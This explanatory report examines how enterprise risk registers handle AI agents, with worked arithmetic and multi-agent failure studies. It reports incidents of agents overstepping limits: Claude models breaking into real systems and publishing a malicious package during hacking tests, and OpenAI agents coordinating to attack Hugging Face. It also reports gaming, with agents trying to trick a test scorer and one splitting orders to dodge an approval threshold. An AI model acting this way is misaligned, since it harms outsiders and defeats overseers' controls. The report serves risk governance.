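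The matching register entry might read: "While trying out tasks on a live website, the agent buys something, opens an account or destroys data, and the company has to compensate the site's owner." The five prohibitions would be the response. This entry would not have covered the tip because it focuses on technical damage. The sample threat analysis in the NIST guide has the same bias, listing four types of harmful action: disclosure, modification, interruption and destruction. The tip's harm came from what its words meant to the people who might read them. It disclosed no secret, interrupted no service and destroyed nothing, and it modified a database only by adding a record, which is what the form is for.

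Nobody could have checked the websites beforehand either, because the pages were chosen at random. But a slightly more general entry, "the agent sends a false statement to someone outside the company", would have covered the tip without mentioning murder or the police. It also suggests a control, which is to let the agent fill in forms but not submit them.

### Break-ins during hacking tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional target's computer. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but an outside partner had built the tests and a configuration error left the connection open. None of the instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

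Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a similar name to the fictional target of an exercise, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. The model recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and so that the attack was authorized, because the names matched and it could reach the company's systems from the test network. When researchers replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

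Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security vendor's database.

A careful manager could have written this register entry: "A configuration error connects a hacking test to the internet, and the model attacks a real system." These models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, so the isolation of the test network was an obvious concern. A natural control for this risk is to test the isolation before each run. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the networks had been isolated as intended, so that control could have prevented all of them without anyone foreseeing that PyPI would be involved.

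The entry would still have understated how bad the consequences could be. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and Mythos 5 carried on despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. At one point it searched for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. A manager who expected a model to stop once it saw signs that its target was real might have rated the impact as minor.

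The entry would also have missed the UK AISI incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Anthropic notes that AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, as was its standard practice for such tests at the time. A check for configuration errors would therefore have found nothing wrong.

The break-ins were hard to classify even after they happened. In July Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward treating the internet as a simulation, and that the models pursued their tasks recklessly. The people who set up the tests would own the risk of an operational failure, while the people who train the models would own the risk of reckless behavior. A register entry usually has one category and one owner, so a manager would need two entries to cover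 both explanations.

### Broad entries and narrow entries

The single entry "agent exceeds its authority" would cover all three cases and the courier's invoice, but it would be almost useless. An agent with enough work will almost certainly exceed its authority at some point, and the impact could be anything from nothing to bankruptcy. A narrow entry covers too little, as the manufacturer's case shows.

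| Entry | Would anyone write it beforehand? | Control it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exceeds its authority | Yes | None in particular |
| The agent creates or alters a document that it is supposed to check | Probably, if someone goes through what its account can do | Remove its permission to create purchase orders |
| The agent cannot match a courier's invoice, so it creates an order with the previous day's date and pays | Only after it has happened | A buyer confirms any backdated order for a courier |

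Anthropic's experience suggests that a broad register entry does not lead people to identify the narrower ones. The company already knew about both problems it blamed for the break-ins. In an earlier business test, Claude Fable 5 had rationalized price-fixing after calling it unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had recklessly searched for users' credentials. But Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Its pre-release tests therefore gave no warning of misbehavior this severe.

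Anthropic could measure how models behaved in the scenario only after somebody had described it. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models misbehaved about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world, partly because the models tended to say they were in a simulation before they acted. Its new tests also recreate parts of the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face.

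A company can get a rough idea of how many scenarios it has missed. Suppose that the manufacturer asks two groups of staff to list, separately, what its agent might do without authorization. One group lists 12 scenarios, the other lists 10, and six appear on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's scenarios. If it also found half of all the scenarios there are, the total is about 20:

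estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The two groups have listed 16 different scenarios between them, which leaves an estimated four that neither has thought of. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate how many fish are in a lake. For a register, the estimate is probably too low, because both groups will think of the obvious scenarios and miss the strange ones. It also doesn't show what the missing scenarios are or how bad they would be.

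The middle row of the table shows a better approach. Quinn and colleagues describe a "top-down" method of finding threats, which means starting from important assets and working out what might threaten them. The manufacturer could list everything its agent can change, such as supplier records, purchase orders, payments and outgoing email, and write an entry for the agent changing each one without approval. The manager does not have to guess why the agent might do so. This produces perhaps half a dozen entries, each pointing to a permission the company could remove or a check it could add.

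The method works less well for agents with general tools. An agent that can browse the web or run any command on a computer can change more things than a short list can cover. Mythos 5 started with little more than an internet connection, and it published software and read another company's database.

### The comparison with fraud and human error

A defender of registers might reply that this is an old problem. A company doesn't list every way an employee could steal from it. It writes an entry for employee fraud, then has one person approve payments and another release them, requires staff to take holidays, and audits the accounts. These controls stop many tricks that nobody at the company has thought of. The NIST guide similarly treats insiders as a class and gives a few examples of what they might do.

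The reply is right that a register can hold a class of events. A broad entry can guide a decision if it comes with controls that work across the whole class. Some fraud controls also work on agents. If a buyer had to confirm every new purchase order, the courier's order would have failed whether a dishonest clerk or an agent had created it.

But entries about people rely on knowledge that companies do not yet have about agents. Auditors have investigated many frauds and know which jobs and accounts to watch. Many controls also work by deterrence, since clerks who know an auditor may check their work have a job and a reputation to lose. A company cannot assume the prospect of an audit will restrain an agent in the same way.

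Instructions to people also leave a lot unsaid. If Anthropic had given human testers the same five prohibitions, it would hardly have needed to add that they should not invent evidence about a murder, because almost any tester would have known that. "Human error" is a manageable category partly because people share enough common sense that their errors fall into familiar patterns. An agent may handle a difficult task well and then do something no clerk would consider, so an equally short description of agent error covers a wider range of events.

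Agents are easier to investigate than staff in one respect, because their transcripts record what they did and the reasons they gave. No company has a comparable record of its clerks' work. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work for signs of other break-ins, then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts in a second scan. It found no other cases as severe as the four it knew about. But an event can still go unnoticed for months if nobody is looking for it. The fourth incident took place in January and came to light in August, and Anthropic's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

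The comparison with fraud therefore supports entries for classes of agent behavior, but the classes should be defined by what the agent affects rather than why it acts. A company can adapt fraud controls for an entry such as "The agent sends money to the wrong party." An entry such as "The agent makes a false statement to an outsider" has a less obvious precedent, so the company would have to work out its own controls.

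### Harm to people outside the organization

The police department, the owners of the 15 systems that installed the malicious package, and the company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted had no part in Anthropic's tests. A register of those tests would not have listed any of them as assets, because NIST ties risks and assets to the organization's own objectives. Such a register includes harm to outsiders mainly when it also harms the organization, through a lawsuit, a fine or a loss of trust.

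Suppose that the manufacturer's agent cannot confirm a small supplier's new bank details and reports the supplier to a credit agency as a suspected fraud. Other customers cancel their orders, and the supplier loses $400,000. The manufacturer spends $5,000 on finding a replacement. If there is a 10% chance that the supplier sues and recovers its whole loss, the manager would calculate the impact as:

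$5,000 + 10% × $400,000 = $45,000

Together, the two companies have lost $405,000, nine times as much. This kind of impact scale gives the least weight to the people least able to complain, so the recorded impact would be even lower if the supplier could not afford a lawyer or never discovered who had reported it.

Agents make this worse than ordinary office software does because they can write to strangers and use other organizations' websites. Even when the direct damage is small, the organization running the agent and the outsiders it affects may see an event differently. Anthropic said the cases in its October report had "minimal real-world impact", which is a reasonable description of a tip that never reached a detective. The Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and said unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

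The NIST guide considers outsiders to some extent. Its questions for valuing an asset cover customers' private information and public trust, and one of its sample threats is a power failure that leaves emergency services and hospitals without internet service. An organization can also make other people's safety one of its objectives. A hospital already does this because its objective is to treat patients, but a manufacturer's accounts department may never have had a reason to.

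The simplest fix is a separate column for harm to others, which the manager fills in before considering how much of that harm the company will bear. The entry for the false fraud report would then have $45,000 in one column and $400,000 in the other. The company should not add the two figures, because that would count any compensation it paid twice. Some harm to others can't sensibly be priced, so the column should also allow written descriptions. A sentence would describe the distress of a murder victim's family better than a dollar figure.

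The response also needs to cover harm to outsiders. A clerk's telephone call protects the manufacturer from a fraudulent change of bank details, but it doesn't help a supplier the agent has already mistakenly reported to the credit agency. The entry has to name someone to tell the supplier and the agency about the mistake, and set a deadline.

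## Interacting agents and risks that cannot be scored one by one

The manufacturer's entries so far all describe one agent. Once the company also has agents for purchasing and bookkeeping, each department head will write entries for one of them, and a more senior officer will add up the results. But an agent's risks can change when it works with other agents, and the total may not adequately describe the overall risk.

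### Safe agents in unsafe combinations

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." Their report, from the Gradient Institute in Australia, covers agents that a single organization controls. It describes six ways such agents can fail together, with an invented example of each.

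One agent's mistake can spread through the others because each treats what it receives as fact, so errors can compound across agents as they do within a single agent's work. Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure. In their example, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A procurement agent then orders materials for 105,000 units at rush prices, a planning agent reorganizes the factory, and a logistics agent books trucks and warehouses in three states.

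Communication between agents can fail even when neither agent has its facts wrong. For example, an agent that monitors an electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. An agent that writes public announcements takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power as normal. The surge in demand causes a second blackout.

Agents may also agree for bad reasons. Monoculture collapse occurs when agents built on the same or similar models share a blind spot. For example, a fraud detection system might use five agents to run different checks, all based on one model. If criminals find phrasing that the model misclassifies, all five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. With conformity bias, the agents influence one another. On a panel planning a product launch, one agent might argue early for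 social media and the others go along with it, dropping options such as trade shows that would have suited the market better.

In the last two cases, each agent does its own job and the results clash. An agent with a deficient theory of mind does not account for what other agents know or will do. For example, a retailer's sales agent forecasts a 300% surge in demand for retro game consoles. The inventory agent orders enough consoles to meet that demand at the current price, while the pricing agent raises the price by 250%. The retailer is left with a warehouse full of consoles. Mixed motive dynamics come from conflicting goals. For example, one agent tries to keep products in stock, and another tries to avoid tying up cash in stock. When the second agent starts requiring the chief financial officer's approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

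Reid and colleagues claim only that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, so one good example is enough to prove them right. The forecasting agent is a poor example, because misreading a chart by a factor of ten is a failure of that agent alone, and a tester could have caught it by testing the agent in isolation. The console example is better because ordering stock for a surge and raising the price are each reasonable, so a test of either agent by itself might have found nothing wrong. A register organized by agent would have no obvious place for the loss.

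The report leaves out impact because impact depends on the organization, so the report helps a manager name these risks more than rank them. It also leaves out interactions between agents that belong to different organizations, which the manufacturer will encounter once its suppliers send invoices through their own agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents with separate owners and private information. Some of these failures, such as agents never discovering another agent's capability, have no counterpart in an earlier classification of failures among agents that share a workspace.

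### Ten agents and one shared flaw

Suppose the manufacturer eventually runs ten agents, one for each department. Each has a 1% chance per month of a serious failure that costs $200,000. Each entry then has an exposure of $2,000 a month, and the officer adds them up to a total of $20,000 a month.

If the agents fail independently, the binomial formula gives the chance of any number of failures in a month:

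chance of exactly k failures = C(10, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(10 − k)

C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of ten. For five agents it is 252, and the chance that exactly five fail is about 2.4 in 100 million. Including the chances of six or more failures raises this by less than 1%.

Now suppose all the failures come from one flaw in a model that the ten agents share, and in 1% of months that flaw makes all of them fail. Each agent still has a 1% chance of failing, so no entry changes. But the chance that five or more fail together is now 1%, about 400,000 times higher.

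| | Independent failures | A tenth of failures shared | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's chance of failure | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Expected failures per month | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected loss per month | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance of any failure | 9.6% | 8.7% | 1% |
| Chance of five or more failures | 2.4 in 100 million | 0.1% | 1% |

The expected loss is the same in every column, just as clustering did not change the expected number of invoice errors. The officer's total is therefore correct as an average, but it does not show a 1% chance each month of losing $2 million at once. The duplicate payments and the theft also had equal expected losses, but their likelihood and impact columns differed, whereas all ten entries here look the same whether the agents fail separately or together.

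The company's records could also mislead it. The chance of going two years without a failure is 9% if the agents fail independently and 79% if they share the flaw. The shared flaw is more dangerous, but it will probably produce a clean record, and the company may conclude that its agents are unusually reliable.

The middle column uses a simple model from nuclear safety engineering, in which a fixed fraction of failures, called the beta factor, comes from a common cause that disables every similar component. Even if only a tenth of each agent's failures come from a common cause, five or more agents fail together in about one month in 1,000. To estimate the risk of a disaster, the manager needs to know this fraction much more than each agent's exact failure rate.

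A reporting threshold can also remove entries before anyone adds them up. Each of the ten agents has an exposure of $24,000 a year. If the company sends only entries above $50,000 to its board, the board will see none of the ten, although together they come to $240,000 a year.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers that pairs of models gave to questions both got wrong. Two related models from Meta chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A model from Google and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although neither company has announced any connection between them. More accurate models also tended to have more errors in common. Buying a better model, or one from another vendor, may therefore remove less of the shared risk than a manager would expect.

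*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found signs of errors shared across providers. All four models it tested got the same six of 46 science questions wrong, and when models from different providers gave the same wrong answer, they gave it with high confidence. The sample is too small to show how common such errors are.

Engineers usually protect against unreliable parts by adding spares, and *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes doing the same with agents by having several reach a consensus. If five agents each get 5% of invoices wrong, independently, a majority will be wrong on only about 0.12%. If they all get the same invoices wrong, the majority will still be wrong on 5%, and the company will have paid for four extra agents without reducing errors.

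Results on legal questions were closer to the bad case. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote provides no way to identify which one. Low individual accuracy alone would not explain the vote's result, since 15 independent models that were each right only 70% of the time would reach about 95% by majority vote. The overlap in wrong answers would probably be smaller in office work, because multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong options.

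The manufacturer can measure how much the errors of two agents overlap when both handle the same documents. Suppose it gives both agents the same 1,000 test invoices and each gets 10 wrong. If their errors were independent, there would be about a 10% chance that they shared even one error. If they share eight, most of their errors have a common cause, and the second agent is a poor check on the first. An ordinary script that compares the invoice with the order may be a better check because it will make different mistakes.

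### Experiments with teams of agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of failures in agent teams. It covers 1,642 records of teams working on programming, mathematics and general tasks, using seven software frameworks. Six experts read about 150 of the records closely and identified 14 types of failure. An AI model then labeled the whole collection. In a test, its labels matched human labels 94% of the time.

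System design accounted for about 44% of the failures, including repeated steps and not recognizing that a task was finished. Breakdowns between agents made up 32%, and poor checking of the work 24%. In one breakdown, an agent knew the required username format but did not tell its supervisor agent, which did not ask and kept failing to log in. Withholding information in this way accounted for under 1% of failures. The largest type of breakdown between agents, at 13.2% of all failures, was a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, which can also happen when an agent works alone. Without it, breakdowns between agents would be about 19% of the total, so much of what goes wrong in multi-agent systems is not due to interaction.

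The seven systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. They ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so those rates should not be copied into a register now. The results of redesigning the systems will probably stay relevant longer. In ChatDev, where agents play the staff of a software company, reviewers had passed a chess program that ran but did not follow the rules of chess. When Cemri and colleagues added a check of whether the program met the user's goal, task success improved by 15.6% with the same model. The likelihood of failure therefore depends partly on how the agents are arranged, which a register entry about one agent does not record.

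Two cases in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) resemble the Gradient Institute's invented cases. In one, agents criticized each other's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found real evidence.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team. They tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, and gave each arrangement the same instructions, tools and computing budget to isolate the effect of arrangement. In an "independent" team, the agents work separately and software joins their results without checking them. In a "centralized" team, a coordinating agent reviews the work. In a "decentralized" team,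 the agents debate. A "hybrid" team has a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents.

The effect of using a team instead of a single agent varied widely. On financial analysis, centralized teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could study news, company filings and operations in parallel. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, independent teams lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%. Some of these teams used one agent to look up a recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the item, when only the third was needed. Across all the benchmarks, teams made almost no difference on average (−0.3%). A manager therefore has no standard factor for converting a single agent's failure rate into a team's.

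Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times, but a manager cannot multiply a single agent's error rate by these figures to get a team's. The figures estimate how much extra computing work coordination failures cause. They cannot be ratios of failure rates, because single agents failed on 53% of tasks, and 17.2 times that is more than 100%. Independent teams failed on 63%, about 1.2 times as many. The amplification measure also had no significant effect on performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

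*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows that if a job fails whenever any of n independent agents fails, it is at most n times as likely to fail as one agent. With three agents that each have a 1% error rate, at most 3% of jobs fail. If the three always fail on the same jobs, only 1% of jobs fail, but then none of the agents can catch the others' mistakes. The limit assumes that each agent's error rate stays at 1%, but that rate may rise if one agent gives another bad information.

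### The Hugging Face break-in

The largest known failure of interacting agents began on July 8, 2026, when OpenAI started a set of hacking tests. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another on a message board one agent had set up, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack the AI platform Hugging Face.

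The agents had several things in common besides their models. They all installed software from one internal repository that was not designed to keep users' activity separate, so they could see traces of one another and leave messages. Some of the test's tasks were also mistakenly impossible. Agents with those tasks usually started looking for a way to trick the automated scorer, which gave them a reason to cooperate. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

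Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as a "sprawling hierarchy". One agent sent about a tenth of all work assignments on the board while it was active. Others agreed to experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the group information. METR judges that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. But the agents duplicated work, got into conflicts, and did not find a general way to trick the scorer during the period investigated.

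Suppose a risk manager had wanted to enter in the register the likelihood that one of these agents would join an attack on an outside company. Across all the agents, it was at most a few percent (700 out of tens of thousands). Among the 533 that had already been on the message board for some hours, it was over 90%, although some may have taken part only briefly. The likelihood depended heavily on whether an agent could reach the others, so testing agents in isolation would have given a figure that was far too low.

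Someone could still have named part of this risk. "Agents that should be isolated communicate through shared software" is an ordinary security concern, and OpenAI later said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The size of the impact would have been much harder to foresee, and a manager might have expected only a few spoiled test results.

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI to study more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they call those agents "often unreliable". OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The incident shows that agents can organize themselves on this scale, but it happened in a hacking test with an unusually persistent model, so it doesn't show how often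 agents that pay invoices would do the same.

### Emergent risks in standards and law

A risk that arises when parts interact is often called emergent, but usage varies. A draft of NIST's *Quick-Start Guide for Using CSF 2.0* (2025) notes that "emergent risk" and "emerging risk" have conflicting definitions and uses only "emerging risk" for simplicity.

Quinn and colleagues observe that enterprises commonly treat a complex, adaptive system as a single source of risk without understanding how the risks inside it connect. They advise analyzing how such systems behave in order to separate the knowable risks from the "unknowable, emergent risks". They also want enterprises to manage risks as an interrelated portfolio rather than as isolated entries in a register. They are writing about complex systems in general, not AI agents.

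Their advice is hard to follow literally, because nobody can list the unknowable risks. Some emergent risks are also knowable. The retailer's loss on game consoles came from an interaction between its pricing and inventory agents, but a manager could have predicted it by asking what each agent would do with the same forecast. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers even when each works as designed, and concludes that checking the components cannot replace checking the system. It is more practical for a manager to classify interactions by whether anyone has tested them.

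Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system in stages: a simulation, a sealed test environment, a small pilot, and full use with monitoring. Simulation lets agents affect one another over many rounds, but it may not produce a rare failure. Pilots are also limited, because staff tend to watch them closely and may correct problems that would otherwise have grown. To allow for the gap between simulation and reality, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If the simulation produced no failures, the adjusted rate is still zero, so the manager could instead apply the factor to the upper bound from the rule of three. After 300 independent runs without a failure, the bound is 1% per run, and a factor of ten makes it 10%.

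European law offers little guidance specific to AI agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act does not define "agent" because legislators chose to regulate AI systems whatever their design. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published nothing specifically about agents. The paper cites a report by the Future Society, a nonprofit, which concluded that the technical standards then in preparation "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The draft standard on risk management partly fills this gap by requiring providers to account for a system's autonomy and adaptiveness.

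Connecting two systems can change their legal category. Nannini and colleagues' list of common uses places a customer service agent under transparency rules normally, but treats it as high-risk if a company integrates it into credit or insurance decisions. They also conclude that a high-risk agent system cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behavior drifts in ways that nobody can trace. Agents that keep adapting to one another can cause such drift by disrupting a pattern that used to be stable.

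### Whether a system-level entry is enough

A defender of registers could reply that dependence changes some probabilities but does not invalidate expected loss. The officer's expected loss of $20,000 was correct whether or not the ten agents' failures were related. Companies also have tools for estimating the chance of large losses. *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk*, from the FAIR Institute, which promotes quantifying risk, notes that enterprise risk programs often use loss distributions and value-at-risk models for market, credit and operational risk. Value at risk is the loss that a company will exceed only with some small probability. If that probability is 0.1% a month, the value at risk is $400,000 for ten independent agents and $2 million for ten that always fail together.

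This is right as long as the losses add up, but they may not. When one of the manufacturer's agents fails, staff from other departments can do its work by hand, and the cost is $200,000. When all ten fail, there are no spare staff, production stops, and the loss might be $5 million instead of $2 million. If all failures are shared, the expected loss is then 1% of $5 million, or $50,000 a month. The entries still sum to $20,000, which understates even the average loss.

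Quinn and colleagues suggested adding a third entry to cover two related outages happening at once, but this does not scale to many agents, because ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more. The manufacturer would do better to write one entry for each thing its agents share. If it estimates that a tenth of the agents' failures come from the shared model, the entry for that model might look like this:

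| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | A flaw in the model behind all ten agents makes them fail in the same month. Staff cannot take over all the work, and production stops. |
| Likelihood | 0.1% a month, or about 1.2% a year |
| Evidence | Weak; the shared portion is a guess |
| Impact | $5 million |
| Exposure | $60,000 a year |
| Response | Install new versions of the model on five agents at a time, two weeks apart, and train staff to run payments and purchasing by hand; $25,000 a year |
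| Owner | Chief operating officer |

The manager must also lower the likelihood in each agent's own entry from 1% to 0.9% a month, or the register will include the shared failures twice. The entry for shared failures belongs to the chief operating officer because no department head can decide how the other nine departments update their agents.

This entry describes the risk well, but its rank depends on the shared portion, which is hard to estimate because months in which several agents fail together are rare. If that portion is 2% instead of 10%, the exposure is $12,000 a year. Staggered updates cost little and would be sensible in either case, but the training is harder to justify at the lower figure.

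The company also needs entries for the points where one agent's output affects another's decisions, because an entry for a shared flaw would not cover a loss like the one with the game consoles, where nothing was wrong with either agent. Listing every place where one agent can write something that another can read, such as a supplier database, an ordering system or a shared mailbox, is safer. A list of planned connections is not enough, since OpenAI's agents were not supposed to have any. If there are many such places, a separate model such as a Bayesian network can track how they affect one another, and the register can refer to it.

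At the manufacturer, one of these places is the ordering system. Once a purchasing agent writes the orders and an accounts-payable agent checks invoices against them, a forged email that gets the first agent to create an order may also get the second to pay for it. Each agent's entry could list the match between order and invoice as a control and give the risk a lower likelihood because of it. For that control to keep working, a person would have to approve the orders, or at least those for new suppliers.

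## Agent inventories and autonomy levels

A rule that a person must approve orders for new suppliers protects the manufacturer only while its purchasing agent cannot skip the approval. If someone in IT gives the agent permission to skip it, every register entry that relies on the rule becomes wrong that day. Using a register means assuming that each entry stays true until the next review, and this assumption is less safe for agents because their models, tools and permissions change so often. Two proposed remedies describe the agent instead of what might go wrong. An agent inventory lists the agents an organization runs, with their owners, tools, permissions and versions. An autonomy level grades how far an agent acts without human approval.

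### How quickly an entry goes out of date

Rozen (2026), in *AI Agents in the Cloud*, argues that a register row can become wrong within a day because someone changed a prompt or connected a new tool. Rozen runs ARMO, which sells software for monitoring agents while they work, and the article recommends buying such software. That is a reason to be careful with the recommendation, but anyone can check the claim about register rows with a little arithmetic.

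Suppose that changes serious enough to make an entry wrong happen at random, r times a month on average, and that a review every T months puts the entry right. The entry is then correct for this share of the time:

share of time correct = (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

With quarterly reviews, an entry that faces a change that makes it wrong once a year is correct about 88% of the time, but one that faces such a change every month is correct only 32% of the time. Weekly reviews would raise the 32% to 89%, but few companies could afford them for every entry. Reviewing an entry when something it depends on has changed is cheaper, but the company has to know what the entry depends on.

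A change rarely makes a whole entry wrong. Three changes to the manufacturer's accounts-payable agent would damage different cells.

| Change | What becomes wrong | What stays true |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | The error rate of 1 per 10,000 steps | The owner, and the monthly check of supplier records |
| IT lets new bank details take effect before the clerk telephones the supplier | The response, and the residual likelihood of .05 | The description, and the likelihood without the call |
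| An employee connects the agent to a messaging service | The description, which mentions only fraudulent email | The owner, and the value of the telephone call |

Rozen proposes writing rows about four "surfaces" of each agent (its identity, data, tools and model) instead of its behavior. A new tool then changes only the tool cell, so staff know where to look. However, only the headings are stable, and the cells under them need updating as often as before. A row about an agent's tools also doesn't describe an event, so a manager cannot estimate a cost for it.

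The commercial interest matters more in Rozen's formula for likelihood, which multiplies internet exposure, autonomy and an "instrumentation gap", meaning how much of the agent's behavior the company doesn't observe. A company that buys monitoring software therefore lowers its likelihood score. Monitoring can help staff find a wrong payment sooner, but it doesn't by itself make the agent less likely to send one. If the gap is the unobserved share of behavior, complete monitoring would reduce the likelihood to zero. Rozen also says that two analysts will put the same agent in the same risk tier because they can observe all the inputs, but reports no test of this.

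### What an inventory record must hold

Banks have long kept inventories of their statistical models, such as those that score credit applications. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) lists the usual fields: purpose, inputs and outputs, business line, importance, and whether someone has validated the model and is monitoring it. Staff can fill these in once for a credit-scoring model. An agent's inputs, however, include websites and the output of other agents, which nobody can list beforehand, and its validation can lapse when an outside vendor updates the underlying model.

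Narayanan and Nagaraj propose software that keeps the inventory by scanning each agent's configuration files. It records the agent's model version, its tools, the other agents it depends on, and a short code that changes whenever anyone edits the instructions. An agent can run only while the inventory lists it as validated. When the vendor releases a new model version, the software suspends the agent until it passes its tests again. The software checks for new versions hourly for the most important agents and weekly for the least important.

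This is a stronger remedy than more frequent review, because an outdated record stops the agent instead of misleading a reader. But it could be disruptive for the manufacturer. All ten of its agents run on one model, so a single update would suspend them all, causing the kind of shared outage the company planned to avoid by updating five at a time. To avoid that, the manufacturer would need a vendor that lets customers stay on the old version for a few weeks.

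Narayanan and Nagaraj tested the design by simulating 17 agents and making one fail. The software blocked the six agents that depended directly or indirectly on the failed agent and left the other ten running. The blocking rule guarantees this result and the simulation used no real models, so the test is not evidence that the rule prevents losses.

The manufacturer could start with a simpler record that a person maintains.

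| Field | Record for the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|
| Owner and purpose | Head of accounts payable; pays supplier invoices |
| Model and instructions | Exact version of each, and the date of the last test |
| Tools and permissions | Reads invoices, orders and delivery notes; edits supplier records; releases payments |
| Connections | Relies on orders that the purchasing agent writes |
| Sub-agents | At most 20 at once, none with permissions that this agent lacks |
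| Register entries that depend on this record | Fraudulent email; ordinary mistakes; wrong goal; flaw in the shared model |

The last row is the most useful for the register because the manager can use it to see which entries to reopen when someone changes a permission. The inventory cannot replace those entries because it contains no events, likelihoods or losses for the company to rank.

### Counting agents that create other agents

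Some agents create sub-agents during a run. If the accounts-payable agent starts three for each invoice, one to read it, one to match it with an order and one to look for duplicates, the company will run 3,000 short-lived sub-agents a month. Nobody would read an inventory with a separate record for each, but a single record for the whole system would not show which sub-agents can edit bank details.

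A workable rule is to keep one record for each combination of instructions, tools and permissions. The manufacturer would then have four records, one for the main agent and one for each kind of sub-agent, and would list individual sub-agents only in its logs. The rule fails if the main agent writes its sub-agents' instructions, because there is then no fixed list of kinds. In that case, the record can state only limits, such as how many sub-agents may run and what they may access.

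The right way to count agents also depends on what the count is for. To trace how a failure spreads, Narayanan and Nagaraj count an agent that works in a loop once for each pass. Ten agents that may each loop five times become 50 points on their dependency map, but a manager reviewing permissions would still have only ten records to read.

### How complete are inventories?

Little evidence exists on how many agents companies fail to list. In the commentary *The AI risk that few organizations are governing*, Sharma (2026), an executive at the consultancy EY, asserts without giving figures that most enterprises can say how many people have access to their financial systems but few can say how many AI agents do. Rozen cites a 2026 report from the software company Gravitee in which 80.9% of teams had agents in active testing or in use, and only 14.4% had full security approval for all of them.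 The approval figure doesn't show how many agents were unlisted, because a company may well have listed agents that it never approved. Rozen also mentions more than 10,000 unprotected AI model servers that the security firm Trend Micro found online, but a model server is not an agent, and the figure doesn't show how many were missing from their owners' records.

A company can estimate how many agents its own inventory misses by comparing it with a second list, as with the two groups of staff who listed scenarios. If the manufacturer's inventory has 10 agents, a search of its network traffic finds 12, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 15. The two lists together contain 14 different agents, which suggests that one is on neither. An agent that an employee runs from a personal account could be missing from both lists.

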